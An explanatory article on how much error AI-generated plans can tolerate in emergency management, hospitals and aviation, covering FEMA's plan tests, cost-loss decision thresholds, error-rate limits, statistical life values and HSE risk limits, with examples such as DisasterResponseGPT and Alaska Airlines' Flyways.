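# Reliability requirements for AI-generated plans in emergency operations, and why "good enough" accuracy differs across settings

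## What is an AI-generated plan in emergency operations, and what counts as an error in one?

An AI-generated plan is a set of actions, resources and timings that an AI system proposes for people to adopt, change or reject. An emergency manager might ask for one when a river is rising, a hospital when it expects more patients than it has beds, or an air traffic unit when thunderstorms close the usual routes. The system may be a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions, or a narrower program that forecasts demand or searches for routes. The system is decision support as long as a person makes the decisions.

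The people who run these services have to decide how often such a system may be wrong. Their error tolerance is the rate of a given kind of error that they accept, and it varies between settings partly because the consequences of an error vary. A reliability requirement is more exact. It states how often a system may fail, under which conditions, and how to show that it stays within the limit. Both require people to agree on what counts as an error, which takes some work for a plan with dozens of connected parts.

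### Emergency operations centres and their plans

When a town floods, an incident commander directs the crews at the scene, and the emergency operations centre supports them from elsewhere. *Emergency Management 101 Toolkit* (Bernal, Chamorro and colleagues, 2026) describes the centre as the physical or virtual location where staff bring information together, support decisions and coordinate resources. The toolkit also notes that in many smaller municipalities, these staff have other primary jobs.

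California divides the work of an emergency operations centre into five sections. In the checklist that Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, uses to review county plans, the management section runs the centre and deals with the public and the media. Operations handles warnings, evacuation, traffic control, shelters and medical care. Planning and intelligence tracks and analyses the situation and prepares action plans. Logistics finds people, transport and supplies, and finance records hours, purchases and claims. An AI system that drafts plans does planning section work, but it needs information from the other four sections, such as which buses are running, which logistics staff know.

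Emergency staff work from a standing plan, which officials adopt long before an emergency, and from incident action plans, written once an emergency begins. The standing plan (in American usage, the emergency operations plan) sets out who is responsible for what, who has authority over whom, and which resources the area owns or can borrow. Clackamas County, in Oregon, updates its plan every four years, and its current version took effect on 19 March 2026. San Diego County opened a first round of public comment on its plan in September 2025, ran a survey that autumn, and held a public meeting on the feedback at the end of January 2026. Cal OES, California's emergency services office, asks counties to submit an updated plan 90 days before they intend to adopt it.

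An incident action plan covers one operational period, often a single shift or a day. Bernal and colleagues list the standard forms. The written plan opens with a sheet that defines the objectives for the period, and assignment lists then set out each group's actions, resources and supervisor.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) distinguishes standing plans, which it calls "deliberate" plans, from incident action plans, which it calls "incident" plans, by the time available and the information used. According to FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), also known as Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101 (CPG 101), planners write deliberate plans over weeks and months in normal conditions. They write incident plans much faster, usually starting from the deliberate plan, and replace some or all of its assumptions with real information about the event.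 If the standing plan overstates how many people a school can shelter, the incident action plan will repeat that figure unless somebody corrects it, and an AI system working from the standing plan can copy it just as easily. Planners have months or years to find a wrong figure in a standing plan through reviews and exercises, but in an incident action plan the same figure may reach a bus driver within the hour.

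### Forecasts, recommendations and whole plans

An AI system in these services can produce a plan, a forecast or alarm, or a single recommendation. The examples in the table are invented.

| Setting | Forecast or alarm | Single recommendation | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency management | The river will top the levee by midnight | Evacuate the east bank by 18:00 | Routes, buses, shelters, crews and times for evacuating the east bank |
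| Hospital operations | Forty patients will need a bed tomorrow morning | Open ten extra beds on one ward | Beds, nurses, discharges and transfers for the next three days |
| Air traffic control | Two aircraft will come too close within two minutes | Turn one of them left by 20 degrees | New routes and arrival times for thirty flights around a line of storms |

A forecast can be scored against what happened, but a recommendation is harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened without it. If a hospital ward follows advice to open ten beds and eight stay empty, the advice may still have been sound given the evidence available at the time. A plan contains both forecasts and recommendations, and these also have to fit together. For example, the same bus can't collect hospital patients and carry a sandbag crew at five o'clock.

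### Misses, false alarms and average accuracy

A miss is a failure to flag something real or provide for something needed. A false alarm is a warning about something that isn't real or an action that isn't needed. How often each occurs depends on the system and on the base rate, which is how common the event is among the cases the system processes.

Suppose a flood alarm covers 1,000 stretches of river in a season and 20 of them flood, a base rate of 2%. The alarm catches 18 of the 20. It also goes off, wrongly, for 5% of the 980 stretches that stay dry, which makes 49 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 67 alarms, of which 18 are right. The share of alarms that turn out to be right is the positive predictive value, and here it is about 27%. In a much wetter season 200 stretches flood. The same system now gives 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, and its positive predictive value rises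 to about 82%, though nobody has improved it. In general, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real events that the system catches and *f* for the share of non-events that set it off:

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the drier season, the alarm is right for 949 of the 1,000 stretches, an average accuracy of about 95%. An alarm that never sounded would be right for 980, or 98%, but would miss every flood. Average accuracy gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm, although few people who live beside a river would consider them equally bad.

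Average accuracy also doesn't show when errors occur. A forecast of bed demand that is right on 98% of days is wrong on about seven days a year. The average is the same whether those days fall at random or all fall in the worst week of the flu season, when the hospital most needs the forecast. A reliability requirement can distinguish between these cases because it specifies conditions. For example, it might limit wrong forecasts on days when more than 95% of beds are full.

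### What can be wrong with a whole plan

Plans have misses and false alarms as well. A forgotten group of residents is a miss, and a crew on its way to a street where nobody needs help is a kind of false alarm. But a plan can go wrong in more ways than an alarm can. In an invented flood plan the faults might look like this:

- A false fact: the plan lists a school as a shelter for 400 people, and the building holds 150.
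- An omission: nobody collects the residents of a nursing home inside the evacuation zone.
- An infeasible step: the same bus appears on two routes at the same hour.
- A feasible but dangerous step: the convoy takes the riverside road, which is open and quick, an hour before the water is due to cover it.
- Outdated information: the plan relies on a bridge that was open six hours ago and has since closed.

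A feasible plan is one that can reach its goal with the staff, equipment and time available. A safe plan is a feasible plan that creates no unacceptable danger along the way. Both terms are needed because a plan can be feasible but unsafe, as with the riverside convoy.

Outdated information is listed separately because it can pass a check that catches false facts. The statement about the bridge agrees with the latest report on file, so a checker who compares the plan with its sources finds nothing wrong. Reports are often late in an emergency. Emergency managers across the US told Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) that their separate systems leave significant gaps in timely communication and data sharing. The resulting study for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, lists ways of handling missing and degraded data among the technologies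 to develop for AI in operations centres.

Several of these faults appear in an early experiment. Goecks and Waytowich (2023), of the US Army Research Laboratory, built DisasterResponseGPT, a system that gave a language model FEMA planning material and had it write plans of action. They tested it on a fictional earthquake in a California valley. A landslide had destroyed houses and blocked the main road to the city, and cracks in the hill suggested that more could follow. The available teams were an excavation team, two search units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team (specialists in the stability of ground and slopes). They compared a human planner's plan with final plans from three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

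The human planner sent one search unit into the city by another route. Goecks and Waytowich report that the GPT-4 and Bard plans had no rescuers beyond the blocked road, although the scenario's list of problems included people who might be trapped there. Checking the sentences in those two plans would not reveal this omission. The GPT-3.5 plan did include a second search, but its wording puts that search after the debris removal, so survivors in the city might have had to wait until the road was cleared.

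The GPT-3.5 and Bard plans also gave some teams more than one task. Goecks and Waytowich took this to mean that the teams would do the tasks in turn, which is feasible but slower. The plans would not be feasible if the tasks had to run at the same time. They credit GPT-4 with avoiding the problem, yet its published plan lists the search units under both clearing the road and looking for survivors. The plan doesn't specify whether the units split these jobs or both work on each.

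The order of tasks affects safety. In the GPT-3.5 plan, clearing the road is task 1 and stabilising the slope is task 2. In that order, the excavation crew would work below a cracked hillside before anyone had secured it, and the plan mentions protective measures only in general terms. The GPT-4 plan starts with the hillside. An engineer on the site would need to judge whether the danger is acceptable, and a well-written plan can appear to have settled that question when it hasn't.

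Goecks and Waytowich judged the AI plans comparable to the human one. Their experiment is good evidence of the kinds of error a plan can contain. It provides no evidence of how often current systems make those errors, because it used one scenario, one human plan and models that are now several generations old.

### FEMA's tests of a sound plan

Emergency managers had ways of judging plans long before AI wrote any. FEMA's CPG 101, Version 3.0, gives reviewers five tests: adequacy, feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance. A newer edition, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans*, is dated May 2025, and Cal OES now refers counties to Version 3.1. The definitions below come from Version 3.0.

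A plan is adequate if it identifies the essential tasks, its measures accomplish the mission and comply with the relevant guidance, and its assumptions are valid. It is feasible if the organisation can accomplish the mission and the critical tasks with available resources in the time the plan allows. Borrowed resources count, but the plan should explain where they come from. A plan is acceptable if it meets the requirements created by the threat, fulfils the decision maker's intent, stays within cost and time limits, and is lawful.

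Completeness is the test with the most requirements. The plan must include all the tasks and the capabilities they require, and cover the needs of the whole population, including children, people with disabilities and people with limited English. It must also give the sequence of the operation (what should happen, when and at whose direction), time estimates, and a description of what success would look like. Compliance means that the plan is consistent with guidance and doctrine.

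Most of the faults in the flood plan fall under one of these headings. The school's incorrect capacity figure and the closed bridge make the plan's assumptions invalid, so it is not adequate. The forgotten nursing home makes it incomplete, and the double-booked bus makes it infeasible. The riverside convoy is harder to classify because FEMA has no separate test for safety. FEMA treats danger under acceptability and feasibility, where planners verify that someone has identified and assessed the operational risks and applied controls. A reviewer who checked the five headings quickly could approve the convoy.

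FEMA describes judgements of acceptability as "largely subjective" and based on experience and intuition, whereas it says an analysis of feasibility should be rigorous and standardised. Software can help check the feasibility of an AI-generated plan, for example by comparing every assignment with a list of teams and vehicles to find a bus that has been assigned twice. An official still has to decide whether a risk to a crew is acceptable. DisasterResponseGPT produced an explanation of why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, but someone still had to check those explanations.

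The five tests define what counts as a fault in an individual plan, but they don't set an acceptable fault rate. A county could apply all five conscientiously and still not know how many faulty drafts in a hundred would make an AI system unfit to use.

### Sixty statements, each right 98% of the time

An accuracy figure for single statements does not supply that number either. Take a plan with 60 statements that somebody could check, such as addresses, capacities, assignments and times. Each is right 98% of the time, and whether one is right has no bearing on the others. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 60 times:

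0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

About 30% of such plans have no errors, about 36% have exactly one, and about 34% have two or more. The average is 1.2 errors per plan. For 95% of plans to have no errors, each statement would have to be right about 99.91% of the time, which allows roughly one error in 1,170 statements.

Shorter plans do better by this measure. If plans contain 30 statements instead of 60, about 55% of them are entirely correct. FEMA already warns planners against lengthy, overly detailed plans because responders do not use them, and the lower chance of error is a second reason to keep plans short. Shortening a plan only helps if the cuts are harmless, since deleting a necessary task to avoid a possible false statement guarantees an omission.

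The assumption of independence will often fail, because statements that rely on the same map or resource list tend to be wrong together. Suppose the 60 statements fall into six groups of ten, each drawn from one source that is either entirely right (98% of the time) or entirely wrong. Then about 89% of plans (0.98⁶) contain no errors. The average is still 1.2 errors per plan, but the errors are concentrated in fewer plans, each with at least ten. If all 60 statements depended on a single source, 98% of plans would be entirely right and 2% entirely wrong.

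Errors can also be more evenly spread than chance would produce. If four plans in five had exactly one error and the fifth had two, 98% of statements could still be right, but no plan would be entirely right. A figure of 98% accuracy is therefore compatible with any share of perfect plans from none to 98%. Finding the real share requires scoring whole plans.

Often only a few of the statements matter much. Suppose a mistake in any of five of the 60 could get somebody killed. If those five are as accurate as the rest, all five are right in 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of plans, and one plan in ten still has a dangerous error. The five may well be less accurate than the rest, because a depot's address comes from a document while the state of a road at six o'clock depends on the flood. If the five are each right 90% of the time and the other 55 about 98.7%, the average is still 98%, but all five are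 right in only 59% of plans. It also isn't always obvious beforehand which statements belong among the five. FEMA recommends outside review of draft courses of action partly because an error that seems minor can turn out, once someone points it out, to have been the start of a major shortfall.

The count of 60 covers only the statements in the plan, so it leaves out omissions, such as a nursing home whose residents nobody collects. It also leaves out conflicts between statements. Two statements can each correctly assume that a bus is free at five o'clock, even though the bus can't drive both routes. Many plans also work despite a minor error, such as a misspelt street name. The 30% is the chance that every statement is right, and the chance that the plan would succeed could be higher or lower.

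## What decides how many errors a setting can accept?

Whether an emergency manager can accept a dangerous error in one of every ten AI-generated plans depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how often people use the system, and whether anyone catches the errors in time. Managers can use these factors to calculate a decision threshold and an error limit. The decision threshold is the probability of an event above which acting does less harm, on average, than waiting. It determines how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The error limit is the highest error rate that keeps the expected number of harms below a chosen level.

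### The decision threshold

Suppose a river may flood a street tonight, and the manager can either evacuate the street or wait. A needless evacuation costs *C*. If the flood comes, the outcome for an unprotected street is worse by *L* than the outcome for a protected one. Call the probability of a flood *p*. Evacuating wastes *C* if the street stays dry, which has probability 1 − *p*, and waiting loses *L* if it floods. Evacuation therefore costs less on average when

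*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 1% if *C* is 1 and *L* is 99. In the second case, a manager who receives 100 warnings, each with a probability of exactly 1%, can expect 99 needless evacuations and one real flood. The needless evacuations would do 99 units of harm in total, the same as missing the flood. At any higher probability, acting on every warning does less harm than ignoring them all, even if most of the warnings are wrong.

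The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If an evacuation would get only half the residents out before the water arrived, *L* would be roughly half as large, and the manager would need a higher probability before ordering it.

### The cost-loss model in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used this reasoning for about a century. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* reports that Ångström's papers of 1919 and 1922 characterised forecast users by the ratio of what protection costs them to what they have at risk. In the modern version, the cost-loss model, a user either pays for protection, whether or not the bad weather arrives, or pays nothing and bears the loss if it does. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule that a user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss. Richardson's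 loss is the whole loss of an unprotected user, which equals *C* + *L* in the notation above, so the two rules give the same threshold.

Real ratios tend to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. For severe weather, *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI forecasting system, focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as more typical in practice.

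The same forecast can be valuable to one user and worthless to another. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have given them. Those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. A user with a very low ratio does better by always taking precautions than by trusting a "no" that is sometimes wrong.

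Probabilities help because each user can apply a different threshold to the same forecast. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single one-day forecast had value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, whereas a set of forecasts that yielded probabilities had value between 0.01 and 0.89. Many of the severe-weather decisions that *GenCast* describes have ratios at which only the probabilities had value. An AI system that tells an emergency manager only that a levee will hold has already applied a threshold, which may not suit the manager's costs.

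The model assumes that people act on warnings, an assumption Roulston and Smith drop in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. In their version of the fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when the shepherd boy calls, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. A call costs $60 and a wolf would cost $600, so the boy should call when the probability of a wolf is at least 10%, and as many as 90% of his calls could be false. The share would usually be lower because he would make some calls at probabilities well above 10%.

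If people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises. Roulston and Smith show that it can reach 58% even when responding costs almost nothing, assuming that all forecast probabilities are equally common and that the share of people who respond equals the threshold. But when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces expected costs by less than 5%. The strength of the effect in real populations was poorly understood when they wrote, so their figures illustrate a possible effect but don't establish what threshold a warning service should use.

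### Decision curve analysis in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold in the form used above by comparing the harm of treating a healthy patient with the benefit of treating a sick one. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin used this idea to develop decision curve analysis, a method for comparing tests and prediction models.

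Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use prostate cancer as their example. A doctor who would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. That choice implies that missing such a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, or *C* = 1 and *L* = 9. Decision curve analysis then scores a test by its net benefit, which is the share of patients it correctly identifies minus a penalty for false alarms:

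net benefit = correct alarms − (*C* / *L*) × false alarms

Their hypothetical test catches 40% of high-grade cancers and correctly clears 90% of men who don't have one. Among 100 men, ten of whom have high-grade cancer, it finds four cancers and leads to nine needless biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, nine needless biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer, so the net benefit is 4 − 1 = 3 cancers found per 100 men. Giving everyone a biopsy would find all ten cancers but lead to 90 needless biopsies, so the net benefit would be 10 − 10 = 0.

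Now suppose the patient has young children and wants a lower threshold, 5%. A missed cancer is then 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The test now scores about 3.5 and a biopsy for everyone scores about 5.3, so the doctor should ignore the test, even though its error rates haven't changed.

The method is only as good as the thresholds it uses. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil surgery at thresholds from 5% to 20%. It justifies this range as above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the point at which not intervening would be unreasonable. But the bleeding rate doesn't measure how bad a missed bleed is, or how much harm an extra night of observation does. If observation is cheap and safe, the right threshold could be well under 5%.

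### A limit on the error rate

The decision threshold sets the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but it doesn't determine whether a system makes too many errors overall. Each decision can be sensible on its own while 10,000 of them together do more harm than a community will accept.

Let *N* be the number of outputs that people use in a year and *e* the share that contain an error. The system then makes *Ne* errors a year. If checking catches a share *c* of them, *Ne*(1 − *c*) get through. Each uncaught error does harm with probability *h*, so the expected number of harms in a year is *Neh*(1 − *c*). Setting this equal to the largest number of harms the community will tolerate, *T*, and solving for the error rate gives

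*e* = *T* / (*N* × *h* × (1 − *c*))

Suppose an ambulance service tolerates one serious harm in ten years, so *T* = 0.1. It uses 10,000 AI recommendations a year, one uncaught error in 100 does serious harm, and its staff catch 90% of errors. The denominator is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, and the highest acceptable error rate is 0.1 / 10, or 1%. In the table, one figure changes at a time.

| Case | Highest acceptable error rate |
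|---|---|
| *T* = 0.1, *N* = 10,000, *h* = 0.01, *c* = 0.9 | 1% |
| Staff catch 50% of errors instead of 90% | 0.2% |
| Nobody checks the output | 0.1% |
| The service uses 100,000 recommendations a year | 0.1% |
| One uncaught error in 1,000 does serious harm | 10% |

A check that catches 50% of errors lets through five times as many as one that catches 90%. Going from 99% to 98% doubles the number that get through, so a requirement that relies on a high catch rate is very sensitive to small lapses.

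*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses the same structure with money in place of harms. In its invented example, a bank processes 1,000 credit applications a month, the model fails on 3% of them, reviewers catch 85% of the failures, and each missed failure costs $50,000. The expected loss is $225,000 a month. To limit the loss to $75,000, the bank could lower the failure rate to 1% or raise the catch rate to 95%.

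*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food assistance payments and gives some idea of how much the catch rate matters across many organisations. In the main case, AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so the catch rate is 64%. If reviewers corrected every flagged error, 21 jurisdictions would meet their error target with AI-only review. If they corrected 60%, only 17 would. In every version, the AI cannot detect some kinds of error, so their catch rate is zero unless ordinary review finds them.

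In the formula, *c* should be the catch rate for errors that can do harm, which may be harder to spot than the rest. If staff catch nearly all misspelt street names but only half the wrong oxygen supplies, using an overall catch rate of 90% would put the limit at 1% when it should be nearer 0.2%. The probability of harm, *h*, also depends on how much weight people give to the output. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats that influence as half of the risk. The other half is the consequence of a wrong decision, which covers how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether anyone could detect the error first.

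Each kind of harm needs its own *T*. A hospital might tolerate 50 needless transfers a year but only one death in a century. If the same errors can cause both harms, the stricter of the two resulting limits applies.

### Reversibility and time to recover

An error that someone can undo before it hurts anybody has a low *h*. Commercial operators can often build in time to undo errors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses prediction markets, where people bet on events and a language model may decide which side won. The operators can restrict the model to markets with small payouts or send only the uncertain cases to people. They can also leave its answers open to challenge, as one service does for 48 hours. These measures reduce the harm from the model's errors without making the model more accurate. A convoy on a road that will be under water in an hour doesn't have time for a two-day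 review.

Some errors can be reversed, but only after a delay, and the harm depends on what happens in the meantime. A town might have one ambulance and, on average, one life-threatening call every six hours, arriving at random. If a wrong dispatch takes the ambulance away for 90 minutes, there is about a 22% chance that such a call comes while it is gone. If the crew could be back in 15 minutes, the chance would be about 4%. A busy hospital or a fully stretched fire service has less spare capacity, so it recovers more slowly and can accept fewer errors, just when it is using the system most.

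### Errors that happen together

The formula gives an expected number of harms, but two systems with the same expected number can present very different risks. For example, 20 neighbouring counties might each have a 1% chance on any day of getting a seriously wrong plan, which averages 0.2 bad plans a day whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, three or more counties have a bad plan on about one day in 1,000, and the others can usually lend them crews and buses. If all 20 use one system that is right or wrong for everybody at once, they all have a bad plan on one day in 100, with no unaffected neighbour to help.

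*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than a mix of noisier, independent judgements would, because the shared rule's failures are correlated.

Buying models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between the models' errors were between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable, because three forecasters who each sensibly give an event a 30% chance will all be wrong in the same direction if it happens. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of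 Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much one would expect independent models to agree, and on which models and questions one includes. The correlations are a reason to doubt that a second model provides an independent check, but they don't measure how often two models would make the same mistake in a flood plan.

### Losses that money can and cannot make good

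A retailer that sends out 100,000 parcels a year and gets 1% wrong expects 1,000 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the actual number will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. At $30 a mistake, adding 30 cents to the price of each parcel covers the refunds. The retailer can judge an error rate mostly by its expected loss, because the yearly expense is predictable and a refund leaves the customer close to where they started.

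Pooling stops working when many losses happen together or when one is large enough to bankrupt the firm. It also fails when somebody dies, because an insurer can spread the financial cost over thousands of policyholders and pay the family, but it can't compensate the person who died. A good average outcome for the town doesn't compensate that person either. Two assumptions that Richardson identifies in the basic cost-loss model are therefore unsafe in an evacuation: that consequences can be expressed numerically, for example as money, and that the user cares only about long-run average expense.

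### The value of a statistical life

Governments nevertheless routinely put a money value on preventing deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now uses $14.2 million per death prevented, up from $9.1 million for 2012. In Britain, *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, published by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial.

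With such a figure, planners can include a death in the decision threshold like any other loss. Suppose an evacuation costs $2 million and would prevent ten expected deaths if the flood came. At the American value, those deaths count as a loss of $142 million, so the threshold is 2 / 142, or about 1.4%. If this is legitimate, emergency planning differs from retail only in the size of *L*. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues for wider use of these values because departments with limited resources would then decide more consistently, doing more about some risks and less about others where the benefits do not justify the cost.

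Leaving out the dollar value can also make lives count for less. ABC News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Its administrator said it would still consider lives saved. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the valuation system, told Newsday that the change in effect set the value at zero and would undermine the rationale for safety regulation. However, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), Congress directed the EPA to set air pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health benefits.

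There are good reasons to put a money value on preventing deaths, but the value can't justify everything its supporters claim. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* explains that the value of preventing a fatality is what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. A value of £1 million means that cutting a risk by one in 100,000 is worth about £10 to an average person. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept £1 million to die, or that an agency may expose a particular person to a large risk because the total benefit to others is high enough.

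The figure also varies by country and method. With HSE's current value and an evacuation cost of £1.5 million, the threshold in the example above would be about 6.6%.

### Individual risk limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

HSE combines money values with limits on each person's risk. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances, whatever the benefits. It regards a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. These figures are guidelines that grew out of the 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which, according to HSE, recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk.

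Between the limits, organisations must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning of this phrase from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to prevent five people from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not. A measure may therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits, which would rule it out in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

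HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but as a rule of thumb its inspectors start from costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. If an emergency manager applied the factor of ten to the American example, the threshold for evacuation would fall from 1.4% to 0.14%. HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for leaving a risk in place.

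HSE acknowledges that the limits "rarely bite", which weakens them as a reply to the objection. The death rate in British construction in 1999/2000, for example, was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. In the wide middle region, established good practice decides most cases, and money values help to decide others. The objection is therefore largely right about everyday safety decisions, but it wrongly treats the total as all that matters.

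The ambulance service's formula shows why the distribution of risk matters too. Let *T* now count deaths among 50,000 residents. With 10,000 recommendations a year, a catch rate of 90%, and a 1% chance that an uncaught error kills someone, an error rate of 0.5% leads to 0.05 expected deaths a year. Spread evenly, that is a risk of one in a million per resident, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But if the errors nearly always concern patients who can't be moved without special equipment, and all the deaths fall among 500 nursing home residents, each of those residents faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from this system alone, which is the limit for the public. The money value of the expected deaths is the same in both cases.

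Accidents that kill many people at once need a further limit. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be considered intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It warns that this limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam, so a county can't simply copy it into a flood plan.

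*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems, and that emergency response and urgent triage have neither a consensus on such rates nor an accident record from which to derive them. It calls for public deliberation like the process that produced numerical targets in aviation. Meanwhile, organisations that adopt these systems are choosing a value of *T* whether or not they calculate it. A county that uses 500 AI-generated plans a year, accepts dangerous errors in 2% of them, catches half of those errors, and expects one uncaught error in 100 to kill someone has accepted 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years.

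## Why can many businesses accept high error rates, and where do they stop?

An online shop can break even on its advertisements when only one customer in 1,000 buys. Suppose it pays half a cent to show a customer an advertisement and earns $5 if the customer buys. A wasted advertisement costs $0.005 and a missed sale costs $4.995, so the decision threshold is 0.1%, and the shop should advertise to anyone more likely than that to buy. A poor product recommendation may cost even less, because it only takes up space on the page.

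Nobody has to correct these errors, because customers ignore them. The shop also repeats the decision millions of times, which makes its average result predictable, and it can change the selection the next day if sales fall. But in most commercial uses of AI, somebody has to notice and correct the mistakes, and the business can accept a high error rate only while this costs little.

### Freelance work that a client can inspect

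Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours. They gave AI agents the original briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted each result as the commissioned work, using the professional's version for comparison. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 the best score reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* was 41.3%, achieved by the model Claude Fable 5.2.

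An AI agent that fails on nearly six jobs in ten can still be worth trying first, because an attempt is cheap and the client can hire a person if it fails. Mazeika and colleagues use this idea in a measure they call autoflation, which calculates how far the total cost of projects falls when each goes to the cheapest human or AI that completes it. If every AI fails, the project goes to the human at the usual price.

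Autoflation leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on finding out that they failed. Let *H* be the human's price, *A* the cost of an AI attempt, *I* the cost of inspecting the result and *q* the probability that it is good enough. Trying the AI first costs, on average,

*A* + *I* + (1 − *q*)*H*

which is less than *H* if *q* is greater than (*A* + *I*) / *H*. With an invented $10 for the attempt and $20 for half an hour's inspection, the AI is worth trying on a $200 project if it succeeds more than 15% of the time. The table applies the published success rates to that project.

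| Agent | Projects completed | Average cost of trying the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | $225 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | $194 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $188 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $187 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $147 |

This calculation assumes that the client spots every failure. If the client spots only 90% of them, Claude Fable 5.2 leaves the client with unusable work on about 6% of projects. Trying the AI first then saves money only if an unnoticed failure costs less than about $1,100. A clumsy logo probably costs less than that, but building plans with a faulty staircase probably cost more, even though the logo and the plans might both have been bought for $200.

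Clients may well miss more failures than the evaluators did, because the evaluators could compare the work with a finished professional version. Even with that advantage, Mazeika and colleagues describe the evaluation as demanding. They also excluded work that nobody can judge without waiting, such as improving a website's position in search results, so the scores come from the kind of work that suits this arrangement best. A county that inspects an AI-generated plan must make the same calculation, but the failures it misses can do far more harm.

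### Route suggestions at Alaska Airlines

Flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan each flight's route before departure, have used a program called Flyways since 2021 and inspect its output. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses dispatchers, and they share legal responsibility for the aircraft's safety with its pilots. The FAA has since hired Air Space Intelligence, the company that makes Flyways, to help organise air traffic nationally.

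The dispatcher still analyses the weather and the airspace and chooses a plan. Flyways runs its own analysis, which includes how the flight would affect others, and alerts the dispatcher if it finds a more efficient route. According to Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*, the dispatcher can accept or decline the suggestion, and the program prompts for a reason if they decline. A dispatcher who accepts copies the route into the airline's existing planning software. The route still goes to the FAA for approval, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*.

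Alaska Business reported that during a six-month trial in 2020, Flyways found a possible improvement for 64% of Alaska Airlines' mainline flights, and that dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. Travel Weekly reported that dispatchers accepted about half in the first months of permanent use. Alaska Airlines later said that the program had found options for 55% of flights, but did not say how many dispatchers accepted.

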